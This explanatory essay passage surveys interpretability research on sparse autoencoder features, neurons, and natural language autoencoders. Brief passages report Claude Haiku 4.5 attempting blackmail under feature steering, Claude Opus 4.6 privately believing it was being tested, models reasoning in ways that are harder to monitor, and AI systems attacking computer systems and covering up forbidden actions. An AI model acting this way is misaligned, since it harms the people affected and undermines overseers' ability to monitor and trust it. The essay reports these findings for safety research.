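Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries on Pythia and found that about 35% of features appeared in only one. This rules out the simplest version of the idea that each dictionary finds a random part of a much longer list of true features. If every feature had an independent 42% chance of turning up in each new dictionary, only about 1% (0.58⁸) would be missing from the other eight. So there seems to be a stable group that most training runs find, and a large group that depends on the starting weights.

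Features in the second group were harder to label on average, but many had sensible labels. One, for example, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A sensible label therefore doesn't mean that another dictionary would contain the feature.

It is uncertain how far this applies to Sonnet. Paulo and Belrose got their lowest agreement with TopK autoencoders. Autoencoders with a plain ReLU and a penalty on total activation, the design Anthropic used, were more stable. Earlier work with smaller dictionaries of this kind on GPT-2 had found over 90% agreement. But agreement fell as dictionaries grew, and Sonnet's largest is about 256 times the size of the one for Llama. Anthropic reported only one dictionary of each size, so nobody outside the company can say whether another run would have produced a Golden Gate Bridge feature. I expect it would, because the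 concept is so distinct, but I am less sure about inner conflict.

Peng and colleagues' evidence better supports treating features as units, because most features in a small dictionary had matches in larger ones. This is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's result, because a small dictionary probably contains mostly the common, stable features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that dictionaries can function well without reproducible features.

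Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space. Two dictionaries can divide the same space differently and both be useful. But a researcher who doesn't find a deception feature in one dictionary can't conclude that the model lacks the concept, since another run might have found it.

### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

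An autoencoder might also find easily interpreted features that come from the text rather than from what the network has learned. Bricken and colleagues checked for this in their one-layer model by shuffling its weights, and the features got much worse. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) repeated the check on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using several kinds of random weights.

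For each dictionary, a language model labelled 100 features and then used each label to judge whether marked tokens in new texts had activated the feature. In the larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. As a control, the researchers gave each token new random numbers every time it appeared, and scores fell to near chance.

The likely reason is that a random network still passes on information about its input. If a vector is a sum of a few directions, multiplying it by any matrix W gives another sum of the same kind:

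W(a₁d₁ + a₂d₂) = a₁(Wd₁) + a₂(Wd₂)

A token that starts with a distinctive direction can keep one through layers of random weights, and an autoencoder can find it there. A label such as "active on the word 'bridge'" is therefore easy to get right, whether or not the network has learned anything about bridges.

Heap and colleagues measured how many distinct tokens each feature responded to. They found that random networks mostly produced features for one or a few tokens at every depth, while features in trained networks covered a wider range of tokens in later layers. The researchers stress that their result is about the scores and does not show that dictionaries of trained models contain nothing the models learned.

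This weakens one piece of evidence about Sonnet, the high average score of randomly chosen features in the labelling test. It barely weakens the evidence from individual features. There is no reason to expect a random network to give similar activation vectors to a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge and the bridge's name in Korean, or to treat the function name "bar" differently when that function calls another that adds.

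### Days in a circle and characters on a curve

All of these tests rest on the assumption that a concept is a single direction, even if a dictionary finds it poorly. Engels, Michaud and colleagues argued in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) that some concepts need at least two dimensions that cannot be separated.

The main example is the days of the week. If Monday is at angle 0 on a circle and each later day is 360/7 (about 51.4) degrees further on, the day n days after Monday has the coordinates (cos 51.4n°, sin 51.4n°). Moving forward three days means turning by about 154 degrees, which leads from Saturday to Tuesday with no special rule for the end of the week. Neither coordinate means much alone, and each restricts the other because their squares add up to 1. By contrast, a network could store latitude and longitude as two largely independent features.

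Engels and colleagues found the circles with sparse autoencoders. They grouped features whose directions were close together, rebuilt the activation vectors from one group at a time and looked at the shapes the vectors formed. Days and months formed circles in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They also changed the position on the circle and found evidence that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use it to answer questions about adding days or months.

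A circle of weekdays has positions between Monday and Tuesday, but these may not mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that adding an early or late time of day shifted the representation slightly towards the neighbouring day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with sentences such as "It was {time} on {day}." Clock times shifted the position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted.

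When the researchers moved around the circle in equal steps at an early layer, the model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days. Gupta and colleagues concluded that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. A dictionary can cover seven states with seven features, but a list of those features leaves out their order, which the model needs for counting days.

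A count of characters has many more values. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. Haiku has to count the characters it has used, although it receives only tokens. In a dictionary of 10 million features, the researchers found ten that track this count. One was active at roughly 35 to 55 characters, another at 45 to 65, and so on, with about two active at most positions.

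The average activation vectors for counts from 1 to 150 lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. The ten features mark points along this curve, and mixing neighbouring features approximates the positions between them well. Replacing the part of the vector in these six dimensions with the average for another count changed where Haiku broke the line. Removing these dimensions mattered much more when the next token was a line break.

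The features and the curve describe the same thing here, but the curve makes the calculation easier to follow. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the current count to line up with the curve for the line's width, which lets the model detect that the end of the line is near. Described with features, this calculation becomes a large number of separate interactions, which the researchers call a "complexity tax". They still found the curve by starting from the features, after first trying to do without them and making little progress. The features also appeared in dictionaries of different sizes, with some splitting according to line width.

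This suggests using dictionaries more modestly, to find structures that researchers then describe in other terms. That is hard to do for inner conflict because nobody knows what scale or shape to look for.

### Google DeepMind's change of direction

A dictionary that does not have to contain the true units still has to be useful. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether features help to detect users with harmful intentions. They compared dictionary features from Gemma 2 9B with linear probes trained on labelled examples. The test used new datasets and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, as well as harmless requests about harmful text, such as asking for synonyms of its key words.

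On unfamiliar prompts, the probe was almost perfect, scoring above 0.999 where guessing scores 0.5. The best single feature did clearly worse. Combinations of features nearly matched the probe on familiar kinds of prompt but fell behind on new ones. The researchers had expected features to do better than the probe on unfamiliar prompts, since a probe might rely on accidental patterns in its training examples.

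One possible reason for the gap was that the original dictionaries, like Sonnet's, had not been trained on real conversations between users and the model. Further training on chats closed only about half of it. The reconstructions also lacked some of the relevant information. A probe trained on them scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new prompts than one trained on the original activations.

Smith and colleagues decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority. Other failures contributed to this decision, including the weak steering results and the findings of *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a 2025 study in which features did not consistently improve on simpler ways of detecting concepts. The same researchers wrote in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that promising results kept disappearing once they found a strong enough method to compare against.

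Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, replied that the harmful intent test was not a fair test of whether a dictionary divides activations correctly. Marks thought it tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few understandable concepts, a hypothesis that could be false even if the dictionary were perfect. Another commenter pointed out that the model's concept of harmful intent may differ slightly from the one behind the test's labels, and suggested predicting whether the model would refuse instead. These are good objections to treating the result as proof that the features are wrong, but they don't help someone who needs to detect harmful requests, since the probe found a direction that worked.

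DeepMind's experiments also had one success, which was finding a flaw in the data. The researchers noticed that a feature for question marks separated harmful prompts from harmless ones well. All the questions were in the harmless set, so a classifier could have scored well by looking for question marks. They corrected the data, which helped the probe too, although they thought simpler methods might also have found the mistake.

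In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a December 2025 talk, Neel Nanda said his DeepMind team had moved away from trying to understand models completely and now chooses problems that matter for safety and checks its methods on measurable tasks. He said autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected explanations for a model's behaviour but did worse than simple methods when researchers already knew which concept they were looking for. The inner conflict feature fits the first use, since Anthropic came across it while investigating a false answer.

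Anthropic has continued to use dictionaries for this purpose. Its June 2026 *Circuits Updates* calls them valuable for studying safety-related behaviour, but says that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about grammar or particular words. Researchers in its fellowship programme tried averaging the activation vectors over a whole message before training the autoencoder. Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the resulting features to ordinary ones as descriptions of a message 77% of the time. The averaged features were worse for identifying a message among ten, with 74% accuracy against 95% for the ordinary features, because the ordinary features often recorded the message's exact words.

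## Whether single neurons already stand for concepts

Many of the problems with dictionaries come from the autoencoder. Researchers can study a model's own neurons without training a second network. The neurons are the same each time researchers look for them, and their outputs fully account for what the MLP layers do. If single neurons already stood for concepts, researchers could often do without dictionaries.

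### The 2024 comparison in Sonnet

A feature found in the residual stream halfway through Sonnet might simply copy one neuron, since the stream there contains the outputs of every earlier MLP layer. To test this, Templeton and colleagues compared the activations of a random sample of features from the 1M dictionary with those of every neuron in the earlier layers. For 82% of the features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. The best-matching neurons they looked at were almost unrelated in meaning to the features.

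To check whether the neurons had clear meanings of their own, the team read the texts that activated 50 random neurons and 50 random features. The neurons typically responded to several unrelated things. In the automatic labelling test, 100 random features also scored significantly higher than 100 random neurons.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because a neuron broader than a feature correlates weakly with it even if the neuron's meaning is clear. Suppose a feature for one bridge is active on 1 token in a million, and a neuron for bridges in general is active on that token and 19 others. If both are simply on or off, their correlation is about √(1/20), or 0.22, and it would be below 0.3 for any neuron active on more than about 11 times as many tokens as the feature. The results from reading and labelling are stronger evidence, but both tests relied only on the texts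 that activate each neuron.

### Two hundred neurons for one verb

In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked how many neurons a model needs for a simple task. Llama 3.1 8B should continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is", and "The parent" the other way round. The researchers used 300 pairs of sentences to estimate each neuron's effect on the gap between the two verbs' scores. They kept the neurons with the largest effects, held all the others at their average activations, and tested the model on 40 new pairs. Their main measure was:

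faithfulness = (gap with the chosen neurons − gap with none) / (full model's gap − gap with none)

For example, suppose the gap is 5 in the full model, 0 when every neuron is set to its average, and 4.8 when only the chosen neurons keep their actual values. Faithfulness is then 0.96. The researchers also did the reverse, setting the chosen neurons to their averages and leaving the rest alone, which should make the gap disappear. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests.

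Dictionary features did no better than neurons. Arora and colleagues think earlier comparisons favoured features partly because they represented neurons by an MLP layer's output, the list of numbers it adds to the residual stream. The positions in that list have no special status. Using the neurons' own activations gave circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better attribution method closed the remaining gap between neurons and features. The researchers also repeated the question about state capitals that Anthropic had studied in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found small sets of neurons for steps such as getting from a city to its state, and changed the model's answer by steering them.

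This is strong evidence that researchers can trace a computation through neurons. However, the dictionaries in the comparison had only about 32,000 features per layer, while Sonnet's had millions. A small circuit can also still be hard to interpret, because each of the 200 neurons could do several unrelated things in other sentences.

### Did researchers misread the early evidence?

Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find some of the first evidence for superposition and now thinks the field misread it. The best-known case came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, where a signal for cars seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah interpreted this as the network storing "car" in spare capacity for later neurons to read. In October 2026, Cammarata reported in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that no later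 neuron reads that combination of dog neurons, and that nobody seems to have published a second circuit showing this kind of storage.

InceptionV1's last layer had also seemed hopeless, because almost none of its neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural changes that researchers had designed to help deep layers learn. Afterward, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions of the network did not combine unrelated things either. They were broader, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had many for particular kinds of car.

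The evidence from language models is rougher. In preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves, and estimated that about 90% of the halves have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. By contrast, when Bricken and colleagues rated the neurons in their one-layer model in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

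Cammarata thinks most of the remaining mess comes from how neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who doesn't know this history would see no connection between the texts that activate it.

The retrained image network is the best part of this argument because it shows that the same data and model size can produce either messy or clean neurons. But the toy models still show that training can produce superposition, even without this famous example. Neurons in other networks also look less clean. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons in AlexNet, an older image network than InceptionV1, gave worse explanations than the directions along which its activations vary most. In GPT-2, *Darkness Visible* (2026) identified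 27 individually readable neurons and about 3,040 entangled ones. The readable neurons route information, while the entangled ones hold content, which a code for a bridge would need. Cammarata could reply that both networks are old and that architecture has improved since.

### How many neurons a token needs

Goodfire followed the essay with measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its MLP layers consists of many groups of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero, the model's loss (its prediction error) rose by only 2.9%.

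They also traced which earlier parts of the network activate each neuron and which later parts use it. Most neurons had a single role or one dominant role, though some were truly polysemantic. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron. From the description alone, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token, and these simulated activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

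The 95% figure comes from a fairly easy test. A random web page is unlikely to resemble the passages that activate a neuron for Colorado, so a description doesn't have to be precise to tell them apart. Passages about Utah would be a better test. The study includes a Colorado neuron with a rare second role involving tornadoes, and a description that left out the tornadoes would still be right nearly every time.

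inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each one needs per token to keep the rise in loss at 2.9%. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as models grew from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. In the model that Goodfire tested, the share rose from 7.8% to 12% after inneratom-ai included the neurons of an expert that processes every token.

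The 286,000 neurons average about 4,600 for each of the largest Gemma model's 62 layers. Sonnet's dictionaries used fewer than 300 features per token, but they described only part of the residual stream at a single point. Verb agreement takes far fewer neurons, 200, because they only have to account for the choice between "is" and "are". Holding the other neurons at their averages preserves whatever the test sentences have in common.

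These counts limit how simple a neuron-based explanation can be, but they don't show whether each neuron has a clear meaning. At the end of November, inneratom-ai was planning a labelling study to test Cammarata's 90% figure.

### The "John" neuron

The 2024 comparison judged neurons by what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, also looked at what neurons add to the residual stream. For example, neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct adds "John" on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatically generated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John.

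Password cracking and the Bible have so little in common that anyone reading only the two prompts would call the neuron polysemantic. To see why its output is the same in both cases, we need a little more detail about how it works. The simple neurons in the first section compute one weighted sum. Neurons in Llama, and in most recent open models, compute two and multiply them:

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

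contribution to the residual stream = activation × w

Here x is the neuron's input, g and u are two lists of weights, and w is a fixed output vector. SiLU(z) equals z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is close to z for large positive values and close to zero for large negative ones, so the first sum acts as a gate on the second. If the first sum is 4 and the second is −3, the activation is 3.93 × −3, or about −11.8. If the first sum is −5 instead, the activation is only about 0.1.

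The John neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so in practice the neuron adds a multiple of −w. Its positive activations occur with the gate closed, so a list of the texts with its highest positive activations would mostly show cases in which the neuron does very little.

To find out what −w does, Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. If vₜ is the lens direction for token t, the neuron promotes that token by roughly the neuron's activation times vₜ · w. If "John" has a dot product of −0.5 with w, an activation of −11.8 adds 5.9 to the score for "John". An activation of −6 on another prompt would add only 3, but the ranking of tokens by how much −w promotes them would stay the same.

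Some of this coherence is unavoidable. A neuron has only one output vector, w, so it can't write "John" on one occasion and "violin" on the next, unless a change of sign happens to switch between them. But w could point partly towards both words. The neuron would then add both every time, and later layers would have to select the one that fits. This is how superposition in neurons would appear in their outputs. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

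That is the most direct evidence against the older picture, but it depends on the lens, which can miss grammar and concepts without single-token names. If a neuron writes "John" along with grammatical information, the lens might not show the grammar as a second concept. The lens is also noisy, though in October Anthropic described a version that discards groups of activations that give poor readings, and found that it recovers the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

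A dictionary feature's activations also don't always match its effects, as with the two features for "green". In Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic found several features that seemed to be about desperation, but only one of them made the model attempt blackmail when turned up.

### What counts as one concept

The John neuron is coherent in the narrow sense that it writes the same name whichever John is meant. The network must represent the difference between the apostle and the password tool elsewhere. The neuron arguably serves two concepts if we count them by meaning, but one if we count them by effect.

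Cammarata's examples raise the same problem. A neuron for the *Titanic* is weakly active on stories of other voyages and on steam engines of the period. It also seemed to have an unrelated function until a closer look showed that it often detects when the next word is "boat". Cammarata says that the 90% figure depends on the chosen thresholds, and is more interested in why things share a neuron. Looking for such connections is a sensible way to study individual neurons, but it makes the overall claim hard to test because a determined reader can connect almost any two topics. A stricter test would fix each neuron's description in advance and then check it on passages that nearly fit.

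A fact doesn't fit in a single neuron on either way of counting. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. Suppose "John" leads the next-best answer by 6 points and eight neurons each add 1.5 points to that lead. Silencing any one of them leaves the answer unchanged, and another name wins only once five are silenced. The neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could still see how the model recalled it. This is similar to the sparse code of shapes and colours in the first section, where the parts are readable and their combination carries the information.

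Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This is important for tracing such combinations because the neurons that contribute to a fact can be many layers apart.

### A bridge code made of neurons

Even if every neuron had one clear meaning, the residual stream could still have superposition. Llama 3.1 8B has 112 neurons for each dimension of the stream, so their output vectors can't all be at right angles to each other. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. For example, two neurons could represent two concepts with the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Each neuron then responds to both concepts, but there is no superposition because the directions are at right angles.

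Individual positions in the residual stream may also have special status. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) found that similar patterns of activity recur at single positions in independently trained models. A position's pattern might come from a few neurons that supply most of its input, though nobody has tested this. Even a position with special status can respond to several unrelated things.

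For the Golden Gate Bridge, the two accounts are easier to reconcile than the titles of the papers suggest. On the neuron account, a passage about the bridge might activate neurons for San Francisco, for bridges, for landmarks and for the word "Golden", and a large enough model might have one for this bridge in particular. Whichever neurons they are, their contributions add up:

bridge part of the activation vector = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + h₃w₃ + …

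Each h is a neuron's activation. If roughly the same neurons are active whenever the bridge comes up, this sum points in roughly the same direction each time, and an autoencoder can learn that direction as a feature. The feature would be real in that it summarizes a reliable pattern in the network, and turning it up would imitate many neurons being active together. But the individual neurons would be better candidates for the network's own units. Attention layers complicate this account because they also write to the residual stream and contain no neurons of this kind.

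Inner conflict is harder to locate in a single neuron. A neuron that promotes the word "torn" would look coherent through the J-lens, but it would not represent being torn. If several neurons for "torn", "guilt" and "dilemma" combine to form the feature's direction, the abstract idea may be represented only by their sum.

Steering single neurons can produce answers much like those of Golden Gate Claude. The *Neuron Persona Library* pushed each of Qwen3-8B's 442,368 neurons up and then down, and asked the model "Who are you?" In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. One neuron made it say it was a smallpox virus. The pushes were large, up to 1.25 times the typical length of the residual stream, and the labels came from a Claude model and have not been checked by a person. Still, the results suggest that Sonnet's claim to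 be a bridge is not special evidence for dictionary features, since pushing hard along a neuron's output vector can have the same kind of effect.

Neurons also have some practical use. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked neurons by what activates them and what they write, without training anything. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods.

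The 2026 neuron studies described here all used open models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) noted that outsiders can't tell whether Goodfire's methods carry over to companies' closed models, though some of them probably do. testingthewaters also asked which texts Goodfire had used, and suggested trying nonsense, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. Only Anthropic could check which neurons contribute to the bridge direction in Sonnet, but anyone could run the equivalent experiment on an open model by finding a bridge feature in a dictionary, listing the neurons that contribute most to it, and silencing them one at a time. The dictionary would have added little if one neuron accounted for most of the feature's activity, but the feature would be a useful summary if it took fifty.

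### Descriptions in sentences

Another approach describes activation vectors without choosing any units. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model they are studying. The first, the verbalizer, writes a description of an activation vector. The second, the reconstructor, is trained to reproduce the vector from that description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair when the reconstructed vector is similar to the original. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, a plainer account of the method, reports that the early descriptions are uninformative and the reconstructions inaccurate, but that both improve with training.

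Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The researchers found cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and they supported these findings with other methods. Sentences can also express relations that a list of active features leaves out, such as whether a character is crossing the Golden Gate Bridge or only remembers crossing it. But a sentence doesn't give researchers a single number for the bridge that they could track or clamp.

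The reward doesn't require the descriptions to be true. A false detail can help the reconstructor if it usually accompanies similar vectors. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the descriptions make false claims about the text the model is reading, at a rate that doesn't fall with training. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that as training went on, descriptions became more useful for predicting the model's behaviour but included more unsupported details. Chen instead trained the verbalizer on the whole range of vectors that would fit a description, which kept the gains and slowed the growth of unsupported claims. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, also reduced false claims, and found that training for too long can worsen performance on some auditing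 tests.

The objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) would apply even if every description were true. A description only has to give the reconstructor enough information to pick out the right vector, and it can do so without explaining why the model behaves as it does.

Feng (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, avoids part of the problem by training a model to write example texts instead of descriptions. The trained model writes passages meant to strongly activate a given direction, and anyone with the original model can check them by running it on the passages. For Qwen3.6-27B, the passages activated 89% of the dictionary features that Feng held out of training. For a bridge direction, this method could produce unusual examples that a search through ordinary text would miss.

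### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

The team that found the Sonnet features has since changed its goals, as Google DeepMind's team did a year earlier. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed mainly to understand networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. Over the previous year, it had moved towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models' thinking at other levels of abstraction.

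One reason is that people may become less able to monitor models by reading what they write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so.

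These reasons concern what safety work needs now and don't settle whether features or neurons are the better units. An investigator can use a feature, a neuron or a sentence if other evidence supports what it seems to show.
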